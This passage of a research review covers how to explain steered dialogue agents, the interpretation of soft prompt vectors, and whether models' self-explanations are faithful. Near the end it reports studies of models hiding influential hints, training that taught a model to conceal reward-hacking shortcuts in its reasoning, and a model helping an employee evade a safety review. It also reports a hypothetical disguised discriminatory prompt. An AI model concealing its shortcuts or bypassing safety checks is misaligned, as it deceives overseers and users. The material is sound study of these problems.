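where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, E stands for the average over what might happen, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The actor is the planner. Training shifts its output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. When training ends, Li and colleagues keep the actor and no longer use the critic.

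In this stage, the planner's output is the output of the self-cloned planner, which no longer changes, plus a correction learned through reinforcement learning.

### How well the steering worked

Li and colleagues tested the agent on Sotopia, a set of 450 social scenarios in which two language models play characters with goals, personalities and secrets. The characters negotiate, persuade or cooperate for three rounds. GPT-4 then rates the agent on seven criteria, including whether it reached its goal, kept its secrets and looked after the relationship. During training, GPT-3.5 rated the agent instead, to save money. The table gives average overall scores with 68 per cent confidence intervals.

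| Agent | Partner: Llama-2-7B-chat | Partner: Llama-3-8B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unsteered | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat after self-cloning | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with the trained planner | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, unsteered | 3.25 ± 0.14 | 3.39 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4, unsteered | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The planner raised the score by 0.35 with one partner and 0.48 with the other. A 68 per cent interval extends about one standard error on either side, so these gains are roughly 1.8 and 2.4 standard errors, and steering probably did help. Li and colleagues also write that the steered model surpassed GPT-4, but its leads of 0.06 and 0.08 are well within the noise, so it is safer to say that a small model caught up with GPT-4 on this test. No people took part, and the researchers say that conclusions about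 conversations with humans would need further testing.

One of their sample dialogues shows how little a score explains. Two flatmates have to divide three books, two hats and a ball, which are worth different numbers of points to each of them. The unsteered agent, playing a character called Donovan, suggests splitting everything equally and calls the items "just stuff". The steered agent proposes a value for each item and revises the values after its partner brings up sentimental attachment. Li and colleagues call this more thoughtful and open. However, the steered agent first values a book at 4 points and the ball at 3, while its instructions set them at 3 and 4. The flatmates also end up agreeing on values without dividing the items. The partner might reasonably ask whether the wrong values were a bluff or a mistake, and nobody could tell from the 64 numbers.

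### Two questions inside "why?"

Suppose a coaching agent of this kind changes the subject from rent to feelings, and the user asks why. An explanation would need to cover both why the planner chose this vector and what the vector made the language model do.

A developer can test the vector's effect by keeping the conversation the same and replacing the vector with the one the self-cloned planner would have produced, which only requires leaving out the correction. If the agent still turns to feelings, the language model would probably have done so anyway, and what the planner learned from rewards is not the reason. If the agent goes back to the deposit, the learned correction caused the turn to feelings. The model picks its words partly at random, so the developer should repeat the comparison many times.

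The test proposed earlier, replacing the messages about rent and rerunning the agent, here changes both the summary the planner receives and the conversation the language model reads directly. To separate the two effects, the developer can compute the prefix from the original conversation and give the model the edited one, then do the reverse. If the agent stops changing the subject only when the planner's input is edited, the messages about rent affected the reply through the planner.

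None of this explains why the planner produces that particular vector for a conversation about rent. Asking the language model doesn't help, because the planner chose the vector, and the model has no access to the planner's calculation, the other vectors it might have produced, or the rewards that shaped it. The model also no longer has the vector by the time the user asks, because the program computes a new prefix for every turn and only the words remain in the conversation. The planner will produce a prefix for the answer to "why?" too, and it was trained to score well with the judge, whether or not the answer is true. A developer could restore the old prefix before asking, but the model could then report at most how the vector affects it.

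If the developer had saved the critic, it could support a fuller explanation, because it estimates the reward for any vector in a given state. The developer would first have to generate replies with some alternative vectors to see what they do. One might keep the agent on rent and another make it ask about the user's last move. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3.6 for the vector that led to feelings, 3.2 for staying with rent and 3.5 for the last move. The agent could then truthfully say that, in training, conversations like this one were expected to go better if it left the subject of rent, and that the choice between the other two subjects made little difference. This is a contrastive explanation in Winikoff's sense, with a separate answer for each foil.

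This answer has limits. The critic learned from vectors close to those the planner was producing, so its estimates for very different vectors are guesses. All its estimates also predict what a particular judge would reward, which may not be what helps the user. The planner does not use the critic during a conversation. The comparison therefore shows what training favoured, but not what in the user's messages triggered the move.

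Learning the vectors from recorded dialogues instead of simulated ones might make them easier to explain. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) describes a planner that uses this approach. A network compresses speakers' behavior in the recorded dialogues into vectors, and reinforcement learning then teaches the planner when to use each one. With a 1.8-billion-parameter language model, the system outperformed ChatGPT in two kinds of conversation. A developer could look up the recorded turns that share a vector and show them as examples of the move, but the examples wouldn't explain why the planner selected it.

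### Reading a vector as its nearest word

A prefix vector has the same length as a word's embedding, so one way to read a learned prompt is to look up the words nearest to each vector. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), which introduced soft prompts in the form described above, tried this with some success. The five words nearest to a learned vector usually had related meanings. When training started from the embedding of one of the task's answer labels, that label was often still among the nearest words afterwards, but this may be only because the vector stayed close to its starting point, whatever it learned.

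Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether nearest words can be trusted at all. Their projection replaces each vector *p*ₗ in a soft prompt with the word *v* whose embedding *E*ᵥ has the highest dot product with it (the sum of the products of matching numbers):

proj(*p*)ₗ = argmaxᵥ *E*ᵥ · *p*ₗ

They proposed that for any task and any target text, some soft prompt projects to that text and still does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

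To find such prompts, they added a second term to the usual training objective:

ℓ′(*p*) = ℓ(*p*) + γ ‖*p* − *E*(*t*)‖² / *L*

Here ℓ(*p*) is the error on the task, *E*(*t*) is the sequence of embeddings for the target text *t*, and *L* is its length. The added term grows as the vectors move away from the words of the target. The weight γ, unrelated to the discount factor above, was 0.01 in the main experiment. The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. The table compares these prompts with soft prompts trained without a target.

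| Task | Accuracy without a target | Accuracy with a target | Relative loss | Word overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| Topic of a news story | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

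On four of the five tasks, the projected text overlapped with the irrelevant target by 94 per cent or more, while accuracy fell by 2 per cent or less. One prompt that sorted news stories by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy projected exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews and projected to a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues also used true descriptions of each task as targets. The average loss of accuracy was about the same, roughly 1.5 per cent, so vectors close to a true description worked no better than vectors close to irrelevant text.

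Part of the explanation is geometric. Each word's embedding lies some distance from the closest other embedding, and any vector less than half that distance from the word is nearer to it than to any other. Infinitely many vectors therefore project to the same word. The rest is that a soft prompt enters before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. This fits the finding that the loss shrank as the models grew, from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

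The experiment shows that a soft prompt's neighbours cannot serve as evidence of what the prompt does. It doesn't show that ordinary soft prompts have misleading neighbours, since Khashabi and colleagues had to train for them. The finding matters most when someone has a reason to hide what a prompt does. The researchers imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and reassures customers with its harmless projection, while the prompt marks down a minority group.

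Unlike a steered conversation, the experiment also used one fixed prompt per task, and every task required choosing from a few categories. Prompts of only four vectors were much harder to disguise, with an overlap below 60 per cent when the researchers tried to preserve accuracy. Dialogue Action Tokens uses only two vectors, so it might be difficult to make its prefix project to a chosen text, but that difficulty would not make the two nearest words a good description of the move.

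### Does a readable prompt work less well?

A designer could train prompt vectors to be readable from the start instead of interpreting them afterward. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out two criteria for this, faithfulness and scrutability. A prompt is faithful if its nearest words capture what the vectors do. They suggest measuring this by the distance from each vector to its nearest word, or by how much the model's output or performance changes when the words replace the vectors. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the earlier one because it covers what a prompt contains but not why a planner chose it.

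A prompt is scrutable if a person can understand the words. Patel and colleagues estimate this with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word unsurprising after the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*P*ᵢ | *P*₁, …, *P*ᵢ₋₁))

*P*₁ to *P*_L are the words of the prompt, and the probabilities come from the largest GPT-2.

Ordinary soft prompts were hard to read. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best ones reached 62 per cent accuracy, but their nearest tokens were a jumble of Romanian words, fragments and the word "yes" repeated. A method that moves each vector to its nearest word at every training step reached 38 per cent, no better than using no prompt.

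Patel and colleagues then turned to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to build prompts out of real words. These prompts are faithful by construction, since the words are the prompt. The researchers added a penalty for high perplexity to make the prompts more readable. For judging film reviews, five-word prompts were 81 per cent accurate without the penalty and 71 per cent with a small one. With fifteen-word prompts, accuracy fell from 78 to 69 per cent. When training rewarded only readability, accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This is little evidence about a trade-off, because nothing in that run rewarded accuracy.

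The penalty did not make these prompts understandable. A sample without it was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and a sample with it was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The words became more common but had nothing to do with films. In a second task, rewriting reviews in another style, individual words became easier to recognise and the content score fell by about 10 per cent. The experiments therefore measured how much performance fell when perplexity was lowered. The loss might be larger or smaller for a prompt that someone could understand. Patel and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability, or that soft prompts may have no meaningful reading as prompts. Their trade-off also comes from small models and from prompts made of words, so it is only indirect evidence about free vectors like those in Dialogue Action Tokens.

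### Tests on newer models

Later work has mostly supported the warning about nearest words. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, cite evidence that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from ordinary language, and train a separate model to describe them instead. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that written instructions and worked examples changed a model's internal activity most noticeably around the twelfth layer, while soft prompts left the earlier layers almost unchanged and had their effect mainly in later ones. If these findings hold, a soft prompt may not encode a sentence.

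The most direct test replaces the vectors with their nearest words and measures how much performance drops. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about ten times the size of the model in Khashabi and colleagues' main experiment. The researchers trained one to three vectors to help the model find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs. Across nine sets of images, the average detection score was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors and 9.9 with the nearest words instead. The words kept about a third of the improvement on six sets and did worse than no soft prompt on two. These figures don't support the researchers' claim, in their main text, that the substitutes retain most of the improvement. The nearest words evidently carry some information, but far too little to replace the vectors.

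In a smaller experiment without images, the same researchers trained soft prompts for arithmetic on Qwen3-VL-2B. The model's input was a list of numbers preceded by ten learned vectors, which had to convey whether to add or multiply. The model answered correctly 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the operation and the size of the numbers. The researchers then looked up the nearest token for each of the 40 vectors in the four prompts. Every vector had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, so the lookup could not distinguish addition from multiplication.

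None of these studies examined a planner that produces new vectors at every turn. Li and colleagues leave open whether their 64-number action vectors have any structure, such as clusters that correspond to kinds of move. The arithmetic experiment suggests that context matters when looking for such structure. The model could often name the operation when the researchers put a list of numbers after the vectors, as in training, but it produced fragments of unrelated scripts when they asked about the vectors alone.

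## Translating learned prompt vectors into words

Looking up a vector's nearest word leaves out what the language model does with the vector. Other methods get a description from the model's own processing, or train the vectors so that people can name them. The most useful check on such a description is to replace the vectors with it, as an ordinary prompt, and see whether the model behaves the same way.

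### Letting the model describe its own prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which works in four steps:

1. The program runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the model's internal activity at one layer.
2. It prepares a second prompt containing several task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
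3. While the model reads the second prompt, the program replaces the activity at the x's with the saved activity.
4. The model continues the text. Because it has just read a list of task descriptions, it tends to write another one, ideally for the soft prompt's task.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on two Llama models with soft prompts that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. They saved copies of each prompt during training and had each copy described. They scored each description by the share of category names it contained and by its word overlap with correct descriptions. The descriptions were often unclear early in training but generally became more accurate as the prompt got better at its task, and the best descriptions included every category name. Longer prompts also produced better descriptions. The shortest prompt had seven vectors, so the two-vector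 prefix in Dialogue Action Tokens might be harder to describe.

The descriptions also helped to diagnose faults. Prompts for grading reviews on a five-point scale reached only 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, and their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". The model did confuse the missing grades, labelling 50 per cent of "terrible" reviews "bad" and only 43 per cent "terrible". But the descriptions were incomplete, since the model still used "terrible" often.

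In another test, the researchers trained prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some words happened to appear more often with one answer in the training data, which created misleading shortcuts. When the researchers changed the second prompt to ask which features the model used, these words appeared more often in the resulting descriptions as training went on. When a description contained such a word, the model also tended to overuse the matching answer. For instance, if the correct answer was "follows" for 65 per cent of the examples containing "outside", the model might give that answer for 70 per cent. This result concerns how a prompt does its task, which is closer to what a user wants to know. It is only a correlation, though, because the researchers did not alter the description and check whether the predictions changed.

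InSPEcT worked less well when Kongsomjit and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks. Its results depend heavily on which layer the activity comes from and which it goes into, and their model had 1,024 combinations to search. For a learned prompt that sorted sentences about musical instruments, the output was about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe. The model had probably copied this from Ramati and colleagues' second prompts, which include it as an example task.

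### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B to read a soft prompt of 20 vectors and describe the task it was trained for. They needed many soft prompts with known meanings, so they took 539 language tasks that came with written instructions and trained a soft prompt for each. They then trained the model to produce the instructions from the vectors, adding ten paraphrases of each instruction to expand the training data.

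The researchers tested the translator on 96 new tasks. For each task, it wrote ten descriptions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best as a prompt on the training examples. They then tested that description on separate examples, scoring the model's answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. The descriptions averaged 0.22, roughly 32 per cent of the soft prompts' average of about 0.7. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 per cent.

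On the tasks used to train the translator, the original human instructions scored only about 0.24 as prompts, so a correct description would also retain about a third of the soft prompt's performance. By this measure, the translator came close to the best result that such descriptions allow. The 32 per cent figure therefore does not measure how much of each prompt's content the translator put into words. The remaining gap probably includes things that instructions seldom convey, such as the exact form of the expected answers, which a soft prompt can learn from hundreds of examples.

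Performance also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. About 16 per cent of the descriptions did worse than a generic prompt that asked for a best prediction and gave no information about the task. For the five-point review scale, the translator wrote fluent instructions for sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and other information, and a reader could not tell from the wording that they were wrong.

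Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe the task, not how the prompt gets the model to do it. Using the method on a dialogue planner would also require many vectors paired with correct descriptions of their moves, which the developer lacks. A new language model would need a new translator.

### Describing a change in internal activity

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, learns without human descriptions. One model turns a vector of internal activity into text, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the training reward as

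*r* = −2(1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

where *z* is the original vector, *ẑ* is the rebuilt one and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is 0 if they point the same way and −4 if they point in opposite directions, so the text has to carry enough information to recover the original.

To describe what a prefix changes, a developer could record the model's activity at the same word of the conversation with and without the prefix, subtract one from the other and have the autoencoder describe the difference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether such arithmetic produces sensible text, though not on soft prompts. For example, they took the activity for "king", subtracted that for "man" and added that for "woman". Across four models and about 30,000 combinations of this kind, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected word (here "queen"), and almost none mentioned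 the subtracted word. These figures are for activity recorded at the word itself. At one position a few tokens later, the descriptions mentioned none of the words, so a developer who recorded at the wrong position could miss the effect.

The descriptions also often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones at the end of training, but the autoencoder then became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activity. A developer would need that ability here. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that these descriptions were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, so they cannot replace rerunning the agent on an edited conversation.

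### Limiting the planner to moves that people can name

A designer can avoid translating arbitrary vectors by giving the planner a limited set of learned codes. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, trained a network to summarise each utterance as three symbols with five possible values each, which allows 125 codes. The network received only the utterance, without the preceding conversation, so that a code would mean the same thing in every context. A separate policy network learned to choose a code based on the conversation.

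Two experts then read five utterances for each code and gave the code a name. Crowd workers saw the name with five other utterances and picked those that fitted. In dialogues with an in-car assistant, the names fitted 71 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on how the network had learned its codes. Some names were too broad to explain much. For example, "requests" covered both "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please".

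Zhao and colleagues also ran their network on the agent's finished replies to see whether it recovered the intended code, a check that Deng and colleagues' planner lacks. The network recovered the code for about 94 per cent of replies in the car dialogues, but in the telephone conversations it recovered one of the two kinds of code for only 61 per cent.

A code explains little if the model's replies don't depend on it. In *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, Hudeček and Dušek (2022) trained a similar agent on restaurant bookings. A simple set of yes-or-no rules identified the agent's action from its codes 75 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for always guessing the most common action. A person who assigned one action to each combination of codes was right 59 per cent of the time. When the part that writes replies was also given the user's words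 directly, the replies improved slightly, but the accuracy of the rules fell to 62 per cent, because the agent could now get information from those words that it previously had to store in the codes. A large language model always reads the conversation directly, so it may bypass a planner's codes in the same way.

More recent planners also use codes. The one in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* has up to 24 learned vectors, but it blends them:

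*z* = Σ *p*ₖ*Z*ₖ

Here *Z*ₖ is the *k*th vector and *p*ₖ is its share of the blend. Utterances grouped under the same vector had similar meanings, so people could probably name the vectors. But if a turn is 50 per cent "suggest", 30 per cent "reassure" and 20 per cent "ask", a developer cannot tell from the names what the blend will do. The researchers leave better explanations to future work. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) describes a policy that picks one vector from a set of 128, and a single vector would be easier to name than a blend.

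### Teaching the model a new word

Another approach is to train a vector as a new word that the model can use in a sentence and define. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed the idea, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and put it in requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. They trained only that word's embedding to make the model give, for example, one-sentence or deliberately wrong answers.

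They then asked the model what the word meant. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although no training example had described the responses. The model's answer depends on how it is asked. The researchers supplied the opening words of its reply and used the new word in the same kind of sentence as in training. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) includes similar questions and reply openings.

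To test the definitions, Hewitt and colleagues put them in place of the new word. They measured how much of the gap each prompt closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
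| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model produced the long descriptions by summarising the model's answers to 12 questions. These descriptions worked well for most behaviours but captured little of the habit of saying "like". A description of a steered turn might similarly capture the change of subject but miss a habit of wording.

A definition can also pass this test without meaning anything to a person. One synonym Gemma gave for the one-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a larger Google model also became much briefer. "I gave you a lack answer" would name something that affects the model but be useless as an explanation.

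A developer could apply the method to a planner by collecting turns steered by a vector and training a new word to reproduce them. The model would then define the new word, which might not capture all of the original vector's effects.

### Describing one steered turn

InSPEcT and the translator describe fixed prompts, but Dialogue Action Tokens computes a new prefix for each turn. A developer can still describe a single prefix by observing what it does. The example below uses invented figures and returns to the turn where the agent stops discussing rent and asks about feelings.

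The developer generates the turn 100 times with the learned vector and 100 times with the neutral one from the self-cloned planner. The margin of error on the difference is then about 11 percentage points. Ten replies of each kind would be misleading, because the margin would be about 36 points.

The developer makes 20 slightly altered copies of the learned vector, and 20 random vectors that are as far from the neutral vector as the learned one is. The developer then generates ten replies with each. If the random vectors also produce replies about feelings, almost any change from the neutral vector might cause the move. This step fails if the alterations are too small to affect the replies or so large that the replies stop making sense.

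**Group the replies by move.** Two people sort the replies without knowing which vector produced them.

| Vector | Replies | Stays with money | Turns to feelings | Asks about the last move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 64% | 17% | 8% | 11% |
| Learned | 100 | 14% | 73% | 9% | 4% |
| Slightly altered | 200 | 19% | 67% | 9% | 5% |
| Random | 200 | 58% | 23% | 8% | 11% |

The learned vector makes the agent much more likely to turn the conversation to feelings, and similar vectors do the same. But this result depends on the categories used to sort the replies. If the only category were "question", the learned and neutral vectors might look identical. The sorters also need a rule for replies that are about both money and feelings, such as "How would you feel about paying that much?"

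The obvious description of the learned prompt vector is "Leave the current subject and ask how the user feels." Another is "Turn to the side of the decision the user has said least about." Both fit every reply that turned to feelings, because feelings are what this user has mentioned least. A developer who writes down only the first description could easily miss the second.

The developer tests each description as a prompt by removing the learned vector and giving the model the description as an instruction. They also try a second conversation, in which the user has talked only about missing friends and feeling lonely.

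| What steers the model | Rent conversation: turns to feelings | Friends conversation: turns to practical matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral vector | 17% | 15% |
| Learned vector | 73% | 65% |
| "Ask how the user feels" | 82% | 6% |
| "Turn to the side mentioned least" | 69% | 68% |

Both descriptions pass in the rent conversation, but only the one about the neglected side also passes in the other conversation. The developer should therefore test descriptions on conversations that weren't used to write them. Even if a description passes, another might fit equally well, and the words might produce the same move through a different computation inside the model than the vector does.

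These methods all describe what a vector does, not why the planner picked it. Suppose the planner produces this vector on every sixth turn, whatever the user has written. The description "Turn to the side mentioned least" would still pass every test above. It would correctly explain why the agent turned to feelings and not to the user's last move, but not why the agent left the subject of rent at that moment, which it did because it was the sixth turn.

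## Asking a model why it said something, and checking the answer

Most deployed dialogue agents have no separate planner, so there is no label or vector to look up when a user asks about a move. The easiest explanation to get is a self-explanation, the model's statement of why it said or did something.

A model can explain a reply afterward, when the user asks "why?", or beforehand, in the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Either way, it writes the explanation as it writes any other text. In the rent example, the agent might answer, "You'd been talking about costs for a while, and I wanted to hear how you feel." Anyone who read the conversation could have written that sentence without knowing anything about the model, so a developer needs evidence that it is more than a good guess.

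### Explanations that help predict behaviour

One way to score an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model chose between two answers to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its choice. A second model then guessed how the first would answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

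The altered cases came from the same datasets as the originals and differed from them in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. There were 7,000 pairs of cases, covering health, business and moral dilemmas. The score is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 33 per cent. A score of zero means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means that they misled.

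Explanations helped for all 18 models. The scores ran from 11 to 37 per cent, so for the best models, explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions. They could not have fixed all of them, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by working out how a predictor would do if it always chose a model's most likely answer. This ceiling was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 36, and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored 35. For both models, randomness accounts for less than half of the gap between the explanations' score and 100 per cent.

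Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess, which the average also doesn't show. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle would have required it to carry on in both cases.

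Moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. A coaching agent deals with personal values more than with medical predictions, so the score for moral dilemmas may be the better guide to how it would perform. The agent also chooses among many possible moves, while every question in the study had only two answers. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the work to free text is an open problem.

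To check whether it matters that the model explains itself, they also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. Self-explanations were consistently better, but another model's explanation gave predictors about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit evidently came from having a sensible explanation of the answer.

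### What self-explanations leave out

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer being explained. Models also tend to agree with users and to invent things, so they can write a coherent rationale for a wrong answer. People often find such rationales persuasive.

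Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, looked for influences that models fail to mention by planting hints in multiple-choice questions and checking whether 11 models referred to them in their written reasoning. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. One was that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time.

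Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it. The two figures don't establish this. The first includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. The second comes from a leading question, and the model could find the hint by rereading the original text. Models followed hints about a user's belief more often than any other kind, in 45.5 per cent of trials, and mentioned them in only 43.6 per cent. This result is more worrying for dialogue, because users of a coaching agent reveal what they believe all the time.

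Simple remedies did little good. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate of mentions only to 21.8 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100 per cent, but they also seemed to report hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none. The 68.2 per cent figure may be too high, because the program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply that said there was no hint. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and led the models to follow the misleading hints more often.

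Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models, when asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately, answered yes to both or no to both, and argued coherently each time. The likely cause is a bias towards answering yes or no, which the arguments never mention. The rate reached 13 per cent for one commercial model, but was only 0.04 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length first.

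A self-explanation can also change when nothing relevant has changed. Szeider gave four models an impossible task, in which every attempt to submit data failed with a new error message. With each tool call, the models had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was presented as clearing the model's internal state and returning it to a neutral baseline, but it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status had less effect.

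The tool's description alone produced the drop, even when the tool's response was neutral. For two of the four models, the drop persisted when the instructions told them to ignore such language and report only on progress. Szeider allows that the description might have changed something inside the models, and that the ratings accurately reflected this change. The ratings would still be useless as a guide to how the task was going. The experiment tested reports of a state, so it applies most directly to answers like "I felt we were getting stuck on the rent". Such an answer may depend more on how the developer's instructions describe the agent than on anything in the conversation.

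Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting flaws in how the model's work was scored, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, the reasoning used 61 per cent fewer terms associated with shortcuts, but the features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

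In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Both runs were small, and the first was not part of any released model. The developer of a coaching agent could make the same mistake without noticing. If raters mark the agent down whenever it admits that it changed the subject because the conversation had become repetitive, training might stop it from admitting this without stopping it from changing the subject.

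### Rerunning the model on an edited conversation

A counterfactual test, the kind of edit and rerun suggested earlier for the messages about rent, avoids relying on the model's word. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour and looks for its cause. They ran it on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots. It works in four steps:

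1. The program gives the model a prompt and collects 30 replies.
2. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, screens the replies for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that can identify the behaviour in a single reply, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new replies, and another model answers the fixed question for every reply.
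4. A judge, also a language model, reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The researchers kept only investigations with high scores.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that the result was between 2 and 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The investigator then renamed the two parameters *a* and *b* without changing the arithmetic, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset"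 did not. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested without working through the formula.

Sometimes the cause of a response is a detail that few readers would pick out. A model that was supposed to write a light-hearted comedy wrote a story of psychological decline because the request included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review because the developer's instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Without that line, it always refused. A user could not have found that cause by rereading their own messages.

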